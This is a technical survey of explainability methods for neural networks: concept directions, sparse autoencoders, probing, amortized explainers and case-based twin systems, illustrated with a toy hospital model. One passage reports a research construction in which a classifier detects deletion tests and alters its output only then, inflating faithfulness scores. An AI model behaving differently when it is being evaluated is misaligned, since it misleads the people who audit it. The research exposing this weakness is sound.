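The direction may also be wrong, because a classifier only has to separate two sets of pictures, and the direction that separates them best can include noise. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the usual way of computing concept directions could produce arbitrary TCAV scores. In one network, noise made the concept "wing" appear to count against a class it should have supported. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that a concept's direction can also differ between layers, overlap with those of other concepts and depend on where the concept appears in the picture. TCAV is probably most useful to a developer with a specific suspicion, who can check several layers and sets of pictures before relying on a score.

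### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

TCAV can only find concepts that someone thinks to test. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) look for directions without a list of concepts. They are the usual tool for dictionary learning, the method Anthropic used on Claude. The idea behind SAEs is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few features at a time. This would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things.

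An SAE is a small network trained on the activations **x** of one layer in the base model. It has an encoder, which turns **x** into a much longer list **z** of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds **x** from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

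‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A module can then apply gradients or ablation to the features in **z** instead of to the original units.

A language model usually writes the labels. In the version used by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy sees only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the share it gets right, so guessing earns about 0.5. (Newer methods have a language model describe a whole set of activations in free text,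 without first splitting it into features.)

This test rates a label by what triggers the feature, but the feature's effect on the output matters at least as much for explaining a recommendation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore adds an output score. To compute this score, it amplifies the feature while a model writes, does the same with two random features, and has a judge model pick which of the texts fits the label.

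### Do the features and labels hold up?

To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real data, four leading types of SAE each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This bias is worrying in a hospital, where a rare finding is often the one a doctor most needs to hear about.

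They also trained SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, keeping each feature's direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The labels of these constrained SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test that edits one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

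These results don't show that SAEs are no better than random. An angle of 37 degrees is consistent with a good deal of learning, and SAEs with completely frozen parts did worse. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the metrics, which seems right, because a label score of 0.9 does not establish that the base model uses the feature.

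Labels can also score well because the test is too easy. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If a random sample of test passages mentions neither, the label "Socrates" alone gets a perfect score. They built a harder test, in which a language model uses only the label to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Across more than 600 SAEs, the score was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would score about 17%.

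That gap is small. Zhang and Wang define dominance as a feature's share of the total activation and treat it as a sign of importance to the model's computation, but the portable scanner in the toy model would also count as dominant. They also found that dominant features were more likely than others to have a near-copy that pointed in almost the same direction, which may matter more for explanations. In one SAE, one feature fired on the word "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", yet adding either to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. An explanation module could list these as two separate reasons and make each look half as important as their shared influence.

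*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the automatic label test to image models and compared it with the standard measures of SAE quality. The standard measures correlated neither with the label test nor with one another, so a developer who picks an SAE by one of them has little reason to expect its features to have clear labels.

### Information the network holds but does not use

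Even with a perfect label, readers can make the more serious mistake of assuming that the feature affected the recommendation. In the toy network, the scanner feature indicates that staff used a portable scanner, but it barely affects the score. Researchers often check what a layer contains with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models encode grammatical properties even when their task does not require them.

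To separate the two, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. They trained a probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

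Probes detected where a phrase began with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Probes detected a word's broad part of speech (such as noun or verb) with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy to 62%, while a control that removed random information left it at 90%. BERT's predictions relied on parts of speech at that point in the network but not on phrase boundaries, although both were easy to detect. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much the property mattered for word prediction.

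This works only if the removal is precise. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of a layer's 768 dimensions' worth of directions to erase grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% in the control, which deleted random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random deletion did even more damage than targeted deletion. When they used a method that deletes only 41 directions, accuracy fell to 79%, while the random control stayed at 94%. So BERT does use grammatical relations, though far less than the original result suggested.

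A network can also use information that probes cannot reliably read. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black shapes. They took a shape that appeared alone in one image and with a second shape in another, and copied its activations from the two-shape image into the network's run on the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could not reliably read the count there. In the last layers, probes read the count from such activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer, probably because the network had already passed the count on to the part that gives the answer.

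Tiwari and colleagues found a similar split among SAE features. They ranked features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they matched the direction of a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Only 22 of the top 200 were also among the 200 with the highest gradient sensitivity. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. On statements not used in the rankings, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore do influence the answer, but a module that picked features by their match to the probe would often pick ones with little effect.

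Features that look specific can also have little effect on the model's output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2 small that each responded strongly to one person's name, in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Ablating one of these features lowered the model's preference for that name, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when fifteen were ablated at once. The most selective features tended to have the smallest effects.

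An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the network ignores a feature. The two oxygen entries in the toy example show how a backup can hide an effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes another case, in which deleting the directions that encoded how deeply brackets were nested and how far apart they were barely affected a small network's predictions. Interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the network did use those directions to determine where each position got its information.

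A module can avoid the worst of these errors if it ranks features by the effect of ablating or patching them, singly and in groups, before it looks up their labels. Some developers instead train a second network to select the features that mattered, but this method has its own problems.

### A network whose contributions add up

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, get exact contributions from inner layers by changing the base model. They build an image classifier from layers with no bias term, in which the output is always a matrix times the input:

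output = W(x) · x

The matrix depends on the input, so the network can still learn complicated functions, but for any one image, multiplying the matrices together turns the whole calculation into a weighted sum. An SAE inside the network passes only what its features carry to the later layers. The score for each class is then exactly the sum of the features' contributions, as in the last layer of the toy model. In one picture of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score.

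The resulting network remains competitive on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but this doesn't help a hospital that wants to explain a network it already has. Removing the yellow feature would also not necessarily lower the score by its 4.3% contribution, because the removal changes the matrices as well as the sum. Finding out whether the network would still recognise the bus in another colour requires changing the colour and running the network again.

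## Can a second network be trained to pick out the features that mattered?

LIME and SHAP have to run the base model many times to explain one patient's recommendation. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that one SHAP explanation takes about 27 seconds for an image of only 32 by 32 pixels. A hospital that wants a reason next to every recommendation could do most of the computation once, by training a second network that takes a patient's record and returns the important features in a single pass. Researchers call this *amortized* explanation. On census records with 13 features, SHAP took nearly a second per record, while an amortized explainer took 0.00015 seconds but had about three times the error.

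The obstacle is that a network usually needs known answers to learn from, and explanations have no answer key.

### A selector and a predictor

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, get around this with a method called L2X, which trains two networks together. The *selector* reads the whole input and chooses a few features. The *predictor* receives only those features and tries to reproduce the base model's output. If it succeeds, the selected features were presumably informative. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

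average over x and s of Σ P(y | x) · log g(y | s ⊙ x)

Here *x* is the input and *s* is the selector's choice, a list with a 1 for each feature it keeps and a 0 for each feature it hides. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so hidden features become zero. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the base model gives to output *y*, *g* is the probability the predictor gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The user fixes the number of features, *k*. (During training the entries of *s* take values between 0 and 1, because gradual adjustment does not work on an all-or-nothing choice.)

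Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary from case to case and charge for each one:

average over x, y and s of [log g(y | m(x, s)) − λ‖s‖₀]

In this version, *y* is the predictor's target, either the base model's output or the true label. The function *m* replaces features that were not selected with a mask value, ‖*s*‖₀ counts the selected features, and λ is the penalty for each one. A third network makes training more stable without changing the objective.

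Chen and colleagues justify their objective in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the selected features reduces uncertainty about the base model's output. But *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation holds only if the predictor gives the true probability of each answer given the values of the selected features. Training does not guarantee this. The predictor also receives the positions of the selected features, which can themselves carry information.

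### How one pixel can give away the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. The brightness of a single pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it selected, and the predictor had learned which positions stood for which digits.

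The objective rewards this, since a code gives accurate predictions from very few features. Jethani and colleagues prove this for a penalty that rises with the number of selected features, as in INVASE. If the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best-scoring selector picks at most one feature per case. When the answer is uncertain, different patterns of selected features can stand for different probabilities, and a large input has more than enough patterns.

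Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical version in which a module shows the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour whenever it is not. A predictor could infer the diagnosis from which feature is shown as accurately as from the full record, even though neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia. A doctor would notice the problem here, but would have more trouble spotting it in a scatter of highlighted pixels on an X-ray.

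### Features that decide which other features apply

The second lemma shows that when answers come from a decision tree, the best-scoring selector leaves out features that only determine which branch to follow. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in a model that predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Images of the heart are informative if troponin is abnormal, but if it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to pick the right image and then leave troponin out of the explanation, because the predictor can infer the branch from the choice of image. A doctor who sees the chest X-ray given as the reason cannot tell that a blood test made it relevant.

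Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which an eleventh feature decided which of two formulas produced the answer. That feature mattered in every case, but L2X selected it only 24% to 62% of the time and INVASE only 38% to 47%. According to the lemma, neither should ever select it. They attribute the selections that did occur to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed number of features, which left room for an extra one.

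### Training on random masks

The repair is to keep the predictor from learning what the selector's choices mean. EVAL-X, the evaluator Jethani and colleagues built to detect codes, trains on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether each feature stays:

average over x, y and r of log q(y | m(x, r))

Each entry of *r* is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and *q* is the probability the evaluator gives to the answer. Since *r* does not depend on the input, the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the answer during training. The evaluator can learn only from the values of the features that remain, so it does not learn to infer the answer from the position of the single pixel L2X selects.

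REAL-X applies the same idea to the explainer. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector learns to choose features from which that predictor can get the answer. The results on the handwritten digits were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X scored close to chance under EVAL-X. On the artificial data, REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

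EVAL-X might favour REAL-X, since the two train in the same way. As a more independent check, two radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays with the regions selected by each of four methods, shown in random order. They ranked the methods by whether the regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08. A control built like REAL-X but with a jointly trained predictor came second at 2.29, followed by INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The gap between REAL-X and the control suggests that the random masks account for REAL-X's better rank.

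The radiologists, however, were judging whether the explanations were plausible. The networks in this experiment learned from the diagnoses for the X-rays, so there was no separate base model for the explanations to match. Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining the data from explaining a model, which requires training the explainer on the model's outputs. If a hospital trained REAL-X on diagnoses and used it to explain a network that relied on the portable scanner, REAL-X could highlight the heart and seem plausible to radiologists while misrepresenting how the network made its predictions.

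### What random masks do not prevent

Puli and colleagues define an explanation as *encoding* if the choice of features adds information about the answer beyond the values shown:

P(y | values shown, these features selected) ≠ P(y | values shown)

By this definition, REAL-X can still encode. In one test, each image had four patches, two with colours and two with a cat or a dog, and the colour determined which animal counted. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it chose the animal that counted in every image and never showed the colour. The random masks had stopped its predictor from decoding positions, but the relevant animal was still the most useful single patch. This is the troponin problem again, caused here by the limit on explanation length.

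EVAL-X did not detect the omission. The encoding explanation scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for an explainer that always showed the same patch and so could not encode anything. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but a short explanation may be unable to reach that score. Their measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice of what to show, which lowered the encoding explanation's score to −0.87. Estimating the penalty requires training more models, which can also be wrong.

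Language models also leave out features that decided their answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives alone or said to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment and for every word it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

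EVAL-X has another weakness that matters more for faithfulness. It can pass an explainer that uses only the text and the base model's final answer. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such an explainer in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. If the model classifies a film review as negative, the explainer lists the words in the review that are most typical of negative reviews. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, against 92.5% for the base model on full reviews. The explainer passed because Hsia and colleagues had set a drop of more than ten percent as the sign of a code.

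The list might be quite a good justification, since those words suggest a negative review, but it would be identical for any two networks that gave the same answer. The two toy hospital networks would get the same explanation for the same patient, even though one relies on oxygen and the other on the scanner.

### Learning from a slower method

Some explainers learn to produce the scores of an established method. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output Shapley values without first computing any. It minimises

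average over x, y and s of (v(s) − v(0) − Σ φᵢ)²

where *v*(*s*) is the output for answer *y* when only the features in *s* are visible, *v*(0) is the output when none are, and the sum adds up the values φᵢ that the explainer gives to the visible features. The values for all the features must also add up to the full change in output. Take the two oxygen entries from the toy example, either of which raises the score by 3.0 on its own, as do both together. The two values must total 3.0, so the closest fit is 1.5 each, which is the Shapley answer. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution gives exact Shapley values. On three datasets, the standard sampling method needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

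The meaning of those values depends on how the method hides features. By default, FastSHAP gets *v*(*s*) from a substitute network trained on masked inputs to match the base model's outputs. Suppose the patient's record has an entry for portable scanners that the base model ignores. Sicker patients get portable scans, so when the oxygen readings are hidden, the substitute will use the scanner entry as evidence that they are low. The scanner entry then gets part of the credit for the recommendation. Jethani and colleagues say that their values reflect the information a feature communicates rather than its role in the model's algebra. The values therefore can't tell a doctor whether the base model uses the scanner entry.

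A more direct approach is to run a slow method on many cases and train a network to reproduce the results. The network can be more accurate than the results it was trained on. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) trained a network on rough estimates of Shapley values, based on 12 random orderings of the features. On a dataset of toxic text, the network's output was closer to high-quality Shapley values than such estimates were, probably because random errors cancel out over many training cases. Consistent errors do not cancel, so a network that reproduced SHAP perfectly would be no better than SHAP at predicting the effect of altering a language model's features.

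Copies also make their own mistakes. For a restaurant review that a model had classified as negative, the high-quality explanation highlighted "not amazing", but the copy highlighted "Better than" instead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues try to predict such failures, either by training 20 copies from different random starts and checking where they disagree, or by training another network to estimate the copy's error. For doubtful cases, they combine the copy's answer with a fresh, slower calculation. On the toxic text, the average squared error was below 0.007 for the half of cases rated most reliable, compared with 0.032 overall. This error measures the distance from the high-quality Shapley values, so a case can be rated reliable even where those values misdescribe the base model.

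### Training on the test

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) aims to train an explainer that outperforms the existing methods it learns from. For images, 14 existing methods each produce an explanation, and a filter discards near-duplicates and any explanation that does poorly on one of ten faithfulness metrics. The explainer first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then shifts to a second objective, which rewards the explainer when the importance it gave a group of features matches the change in the base model's output after those features are deleted. In Guo and colleagues' comparison with existing methods on the same ten metrics, the explainer had the best or joint best average rank on all 12 tasks.

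Adding the second objective raised the correlation between importance and effect on retinal scans from 0.032, for an explainer trained by imitation alone, to 0.217. But this metric has the same formula as the second objective. A good score on new images is evidence that the explainer learned to predict how deletions affect the base model, though it is weak evidence about anything that deletion tests miss. The comparison with LIME and SHAP's sampling method also gave DeepFaith an advantage, because those methods got only 10 samples per explanation, when they would normally use hundreds or thousands.

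Hsia and colleagues showed how far such scores can rise without the explanations improving. They gave a text classifier a detector that recognised when a tester had deleted words, and changed the classifier's output only in those cases. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.38 to 0.82, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65. DeepFaith does not tamper with the base model in this way, but a developer who has trained an explainer on deletion scores should still test it by another method, such as planting a known cause or editing one real-world concept.

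Scrambling the base model's weights would be another useful test. Once trained, L2X and DeepFaith produce explanations from the input without running the base model, so their explanations would stay the same until someone retrained the explainer. The same thing happens when a hospital updates its network but keeps the old explainer, whose explanations then describe a model no longer in use. One safeguard that takes little compute is to delete the features the explainer selects, run the current base model once more and see whether the recommendation changes.

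## How does a module find similar past cases?

An explanation module can also support a recommendation with a similar past case. To explain why it recommends admitting a patient, it shows the doctor an earlier patient with similar readings whom the hospital admitted, rather than naming low blood oxygen as the reason. Much of the appeal is that the doctor can look that patient up. But whether the past case reveals anything about the network depends on how the module measures similarity, and different measures can pick patients with opposite outcomes.

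### Case-based reasoning and twin systems

The idea comes from *case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI in which a system solves a new problem by finding similar old ones. A full system retrieves the most similar cases from its records, reuses their solutions, revises them to fit the new problem and retains the result for next time. Retrieval usually uses the *k-nearest neighbours* method, which measures the distance from the new case to every stored case and returns the *k* closest. Estate agents do something similar when they price a house from recent sales of comparable houses.

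When such a system makes its own prediction, the retrieved cases are the actual basis for its answer. In a twin system, they have to explain the answer of a different system. Keane and Kenny define a twin system by five conditions:

1. It combines a neural network with a case-based technique, usually k-nearest neighbours, to provide both accuracy and interpretability.
2. The two run side by side as separate modules.
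3. Both use the same dataset, so the network's training examples double as the library of past cases.
4. Some description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights, goes into the retrieval step.
5. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based module explains them.

The retrieved cases are relevant to the network because the module uses weights transferred from it. Without that transfer, the module would give the same explanations for any two networks trained on the same data. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full and found only 21 distinct systems that met all five conditions. Most of the others were pipelines, in which a network prepares the features and the case-based system makes the prediction.

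### How the weights developed

The first twin systems date from 1999, when Shin and Park, at the South Korean institute KAIST, paired small networks with retrieval from the same records. Their group compared four ways of weighting the features. One of them, *sensitivity*, is a removal test averaged over the training data:

weight of feature i = average over training cases of |output − output with feature i set to zero|

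Sensitivity and a measure called activity tended to do best, though the results varied between datasets. Explanation was only one aim of Shin, Yun and Kim's *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning to Data Mining*, which also recommends combining neural networks with memory-based learning for large datasets and changing situations.

In the same year, Caruana and colleagues proposed using past cases to explain the predictions of a network that estimated which pneumonia patients would die. Their method retrieved the past patient whose hidden-layer activations were closest to those of the new patient. According to Keane and Kenny, Caruana's group reported neither detailed results nor user trials, but later reviews usually credit the group with the idea and overlook the Korean work.

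Sensitivity gives one *global* set of weights for all cases, although a feature can matter a great deal for one case and not at all for another. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculated *local* weights instead. Their module makes altered copies of the new case by changing one feature at a time, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight in the search for neighbours. (LIME uses much the same local fit, but Nugent and Cunningham published theirs eleven years earlier.)

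One module was tested on a network that predicts blood alcohol. For a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The module retrieved a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It attributed his lower level to the longer drinking time and the smaller amount. For a man who had drunk nothing, the module correctly found that only the amount mattered, which a global set of feature weights would have missed. Body weight and sex make no difference at zero units.

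However, local weights are harder for a user to check. The module ignored the 9 kg difference between the two drinkers, but in another example it treated a difference of 5 kg as significant. That could accurately describe the network in two different regions, or one of the linear fits could be poor, and the user can't tell which.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared old and new weighting methods on small networks and image networks. LIME was not appreciably better than the global methods, including sensitivity. Their own method, COLE, which compares cases by the contributions of their features, performed best. They judged the methods by how well the retrieved neighbours matched the network's predictions, although neighbours can match a prediction without reflecting how the network reached it.

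### Retrieval step by step

The developer first chooses the layer of the network in which to compare cases. This choice strongly affects which cases the module retrieves. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) retrieved the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a blue car, using different layers of an image network with 20 convolutional layers. The early layers mostly returned images with similar colours and textures. The middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and the last layers returned more varied vehicles, some of which looked little like the original.

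Dong and colleagues also let the neighbours vote on what each image showed. On a collection of animals and vehicles, votes based on layer 16 or 19 were about as accurate as the network, but votes based on layer 15 were much less accurate. On handwritten digits and clothing, votes based on the middle layers were more accurate than the network itself. The extra accuracy is good for a classifier but a problem for explaining the original network, because when the neighbours correctly outvote the network, they are precedents for an answer it did not give.

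After the developer chooses a layer, the module runs every past case through the network and stores that layer's activations. The hospital has to repeat this whenever it updates the network. For a new patient, the module computes activations from the same layer, applies any weights, and ranks the past cases with a *relevance metric*, a formula that scores each one's relevance to the new case.

The simplest metric compares the raw records without using the network. This takes little computation, but the result depends on the units. In the blood-alcohol example, a difference of 9 kg counts thirty times as much as a difference of 0.3 units of alcohol unless someone rescales the features. The metric also gives the same precedents for every network.

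Comparing activations does use the network, but it treats all learned features as equally important. COLE instead measures the distance between contributions to the recommended output:

distance = √ Σ (contribution of feature i in the new case − contribution of feature i in the past case)²

All the differences are then measured in points of the score, and features with little effect on the output contribute little to the comparison. The two metrics can rank the same patients in opposite orders.

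### Two past patients in the toy model

Suppose the toy hospital's records contain two past patients, A and B. The table lists each patient's activations in the same order as before (low blood oxygen, improvement since yesterday, portable scanner used).

| Patient | Activations | Score | Recommendation | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | (2, 1, 3) | 2.8 | Admit | | |
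| A | (1, 1, 3) | 1.3 | Do not admit | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | Admit | 3.0 | 0.3 |

A is nearer to the new patient in activations, because A differs by one unit of oxygen and B by three units of scanner. But B is much nearer in contributions, because one unit of oxygen changes the score by 1.5 points and three units of scanner change it by only 0.3. The network recommended admission for B but not for A, so a module that compared activations would support the recommendation to admit the new patient by citing a patient whom the network would have sent home.

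The second toy network swaps the weights for oxygen and the scanner. It computes the same activations for all three patients, so a module that compares activations picks A again, even though the two networks rely on different inputs. A module that compares contributions now also picks A, which is at a distance of 0.1, while B is at 4.5. The second network gives A a score of 4.1, which means admission, and B a score of −0.3. Comparing contributions thus picks a patient with low oxygen for the network that relies on oxygen, and a patient examined with a portable scanner for the network that relies on the scanner.

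In earlier layers, a module has to estimate the contributions. One method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reports that DeepLIFT gave the best results for twin systems with small networks and with image networks.

### Showing the case to the user

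Even a well-chosen case can mislead if the module displays it badly. Nugent and Cunningham credit McSherry with observing that some features of a retrieved case may count against the prediction. Patient B and the new patient were both improving, which lowered both scores by 0.5, but a doctor who sees the two records side by side might conclude that improvement was a reason for admission. The module can prevent this mistake by showing whether each feature raised or lowered the score. Few users can compare every feature in records with thirty or more, and Keane and Kenny suggest showing only the five most predictive.

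The module must also show whether a displayed outcome is what happened to the earlier patient or what the network recommends for that patient. In the toy model, the network gives a recommendation for both past patients, but their doctors may have decided otherwise. The difference can be informative when the network makes a mistake. Keane and Kenny describe an image network that misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images looked like 6s but were labeled 0. A user who sees them can understand how the network might have made the error, although proving that those images caused it requires a test of training influence.

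### Testing relevance metrics

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applies three tests to 14 relevance metrics, using two collections each of images, texts and tables. One is the *model randomization test*, which Adebayo and colleagues used on heatmaps. Here it compares a metric's ranking of the training cases under the trained network with its ranking under a network with random weights. The two rankings should have little in common.

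The *identical class test* checks whether the top-ranked case has the same label as the network's prediction. A metric fails if it ranks a picture of a dog first when the prediction is "cat". For the *identical subclass test*, researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained networks to tell them apart. The top-ranked case then had to come from the same original class as the new case. For example, if cats and frogs both belong to the class "animal", a frog is a poor precedent for calling a cat an animal.

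Some of the metrics compare inputs or activations. Others compare *gradients*, which here describe how the network's error on a case would change if each of its weights changed slightly. Training on a case moves the weights against this gradient, so two cases with similar gradients would change the network in similar ways. The new case has no recorded outcome, so the metric uses the network's own prediction as its label. The *gradient cosine* compares the directions of two gradients, *g* and *g′*, and ignores their lengths:

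gradient cosine = (g · g′) ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖g′‖)

*Influence functions* also use gradients, but they estimate how much the error on the new case would grow if a given training case were missing. The averages for some of the metrics were:

| Relevance metric | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
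| Cosine of activations in all layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Distance between inputs was bound to fail the randomization test, because it doesn't use the network. Activations from all layers failed because the trained and random networks gave very similar rankings on some datasets, with correlations above 0.7. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, which did best on both class tests and passed the randomization test. They did not test a metric based on contributions, so their results don't show whether the gradient cosine would beat COLE.

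Influence functions did badly at finding cases of the same class because a few training cases had extremely long gradients. The metric depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so these cases came up as the most relevant precedent for many images, whatever their class. The gradient dot product has the same weakness. Dividing by the lengths removes it, and influence functions with this correction found a case of the same class 77.9% of the time. Influence functions may still measure influence correctly despite a low score on this test, since a training case from another class can have a large effect on a prediction.

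### Why the right class is not enough

Hanawa and colleagues use the two class tests to assess plausibility and the randomization test to assess faithfulness. The figure of 99.6% is easy to misread as evidence of faithfulness. A module could score 100% on the identical class test by picking a random past patient whose outcome matches the recommendation, without using any information about how the network reached that recommendation.

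The gradient cosine also gets help from the labels. For a network with a single layer, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to the layer, and *r* is the list of errors in the predicted probabilities, measured against the label. With only two possible outputs, such as "admit" and "do not admit", the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. If the inputs are never negative, as in the toy model's last layer, the second factor can't be negative either. A patient with the other label therefore can't outrank a patient with the matching label, whatever weights the network has learned. This ranking is not guaranteed in deeper networks with more classes, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the error factor was important there too. It did not help with subclasses, and used alone it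 scored about as well as chance on them.

A faithful precedent can fail the identical class test. A is the right precedent for the second toy network, because the network recommends admitting both A and the new patient based on the scanner. But if A was not very ill and the doctors sent A home, A's label in the records is "do not admit", and A fails the test. A doctor who saw that precedent would have good reason to distrust the network.

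The randomization test is too weak to fill this gap. A stronger test would be to plant a different cue in each of two networks and check whether the retrieved cases differ accordingly.

### Cases that are not the nearest

The nearest case is not always the most useful to show. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) argue in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that a module should select cases by how well they explain, and that users may not see why a retrieved case is relevant.

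Doyle and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a case between the new one and the decision boundary is more convincing than the nearest case. Suppose the hospital's records also contain a patient with activations (2.1, 1, 3) and a score of 2.95. Measured by contributions, this patient is 0.15 away from the new one, half as far as B. But a doctor could object that this patient had a stronger case for admission than the new one. B's score of 2.5 lies between the new patient's 2.8 and the threshold of 2, so if admission was right for B, it should be right for the new patient. This *a fortiori* ("all the more so") argument is about whether the recommendation is right, and it works only if the score is a good measure of how much patients need admission.

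A module can also show what would have changed the output. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, distinguish three kinds of explanatory case with the example of a farmer whose system predicts 23 tons of grass for the coming week:

- A *factual* case is a precedent, such as a week two years ago with similar weather and fertiliser use that yielded 22.5 tons.
- A *counterfactual* case shows a change that would alter the prediction, for example that doubling the fertiliser would raise it to 28 tons.
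- A *semi-factual* case shows a change that would not, for example that even with twice the fertiliser the prediction would still be 23 tons.

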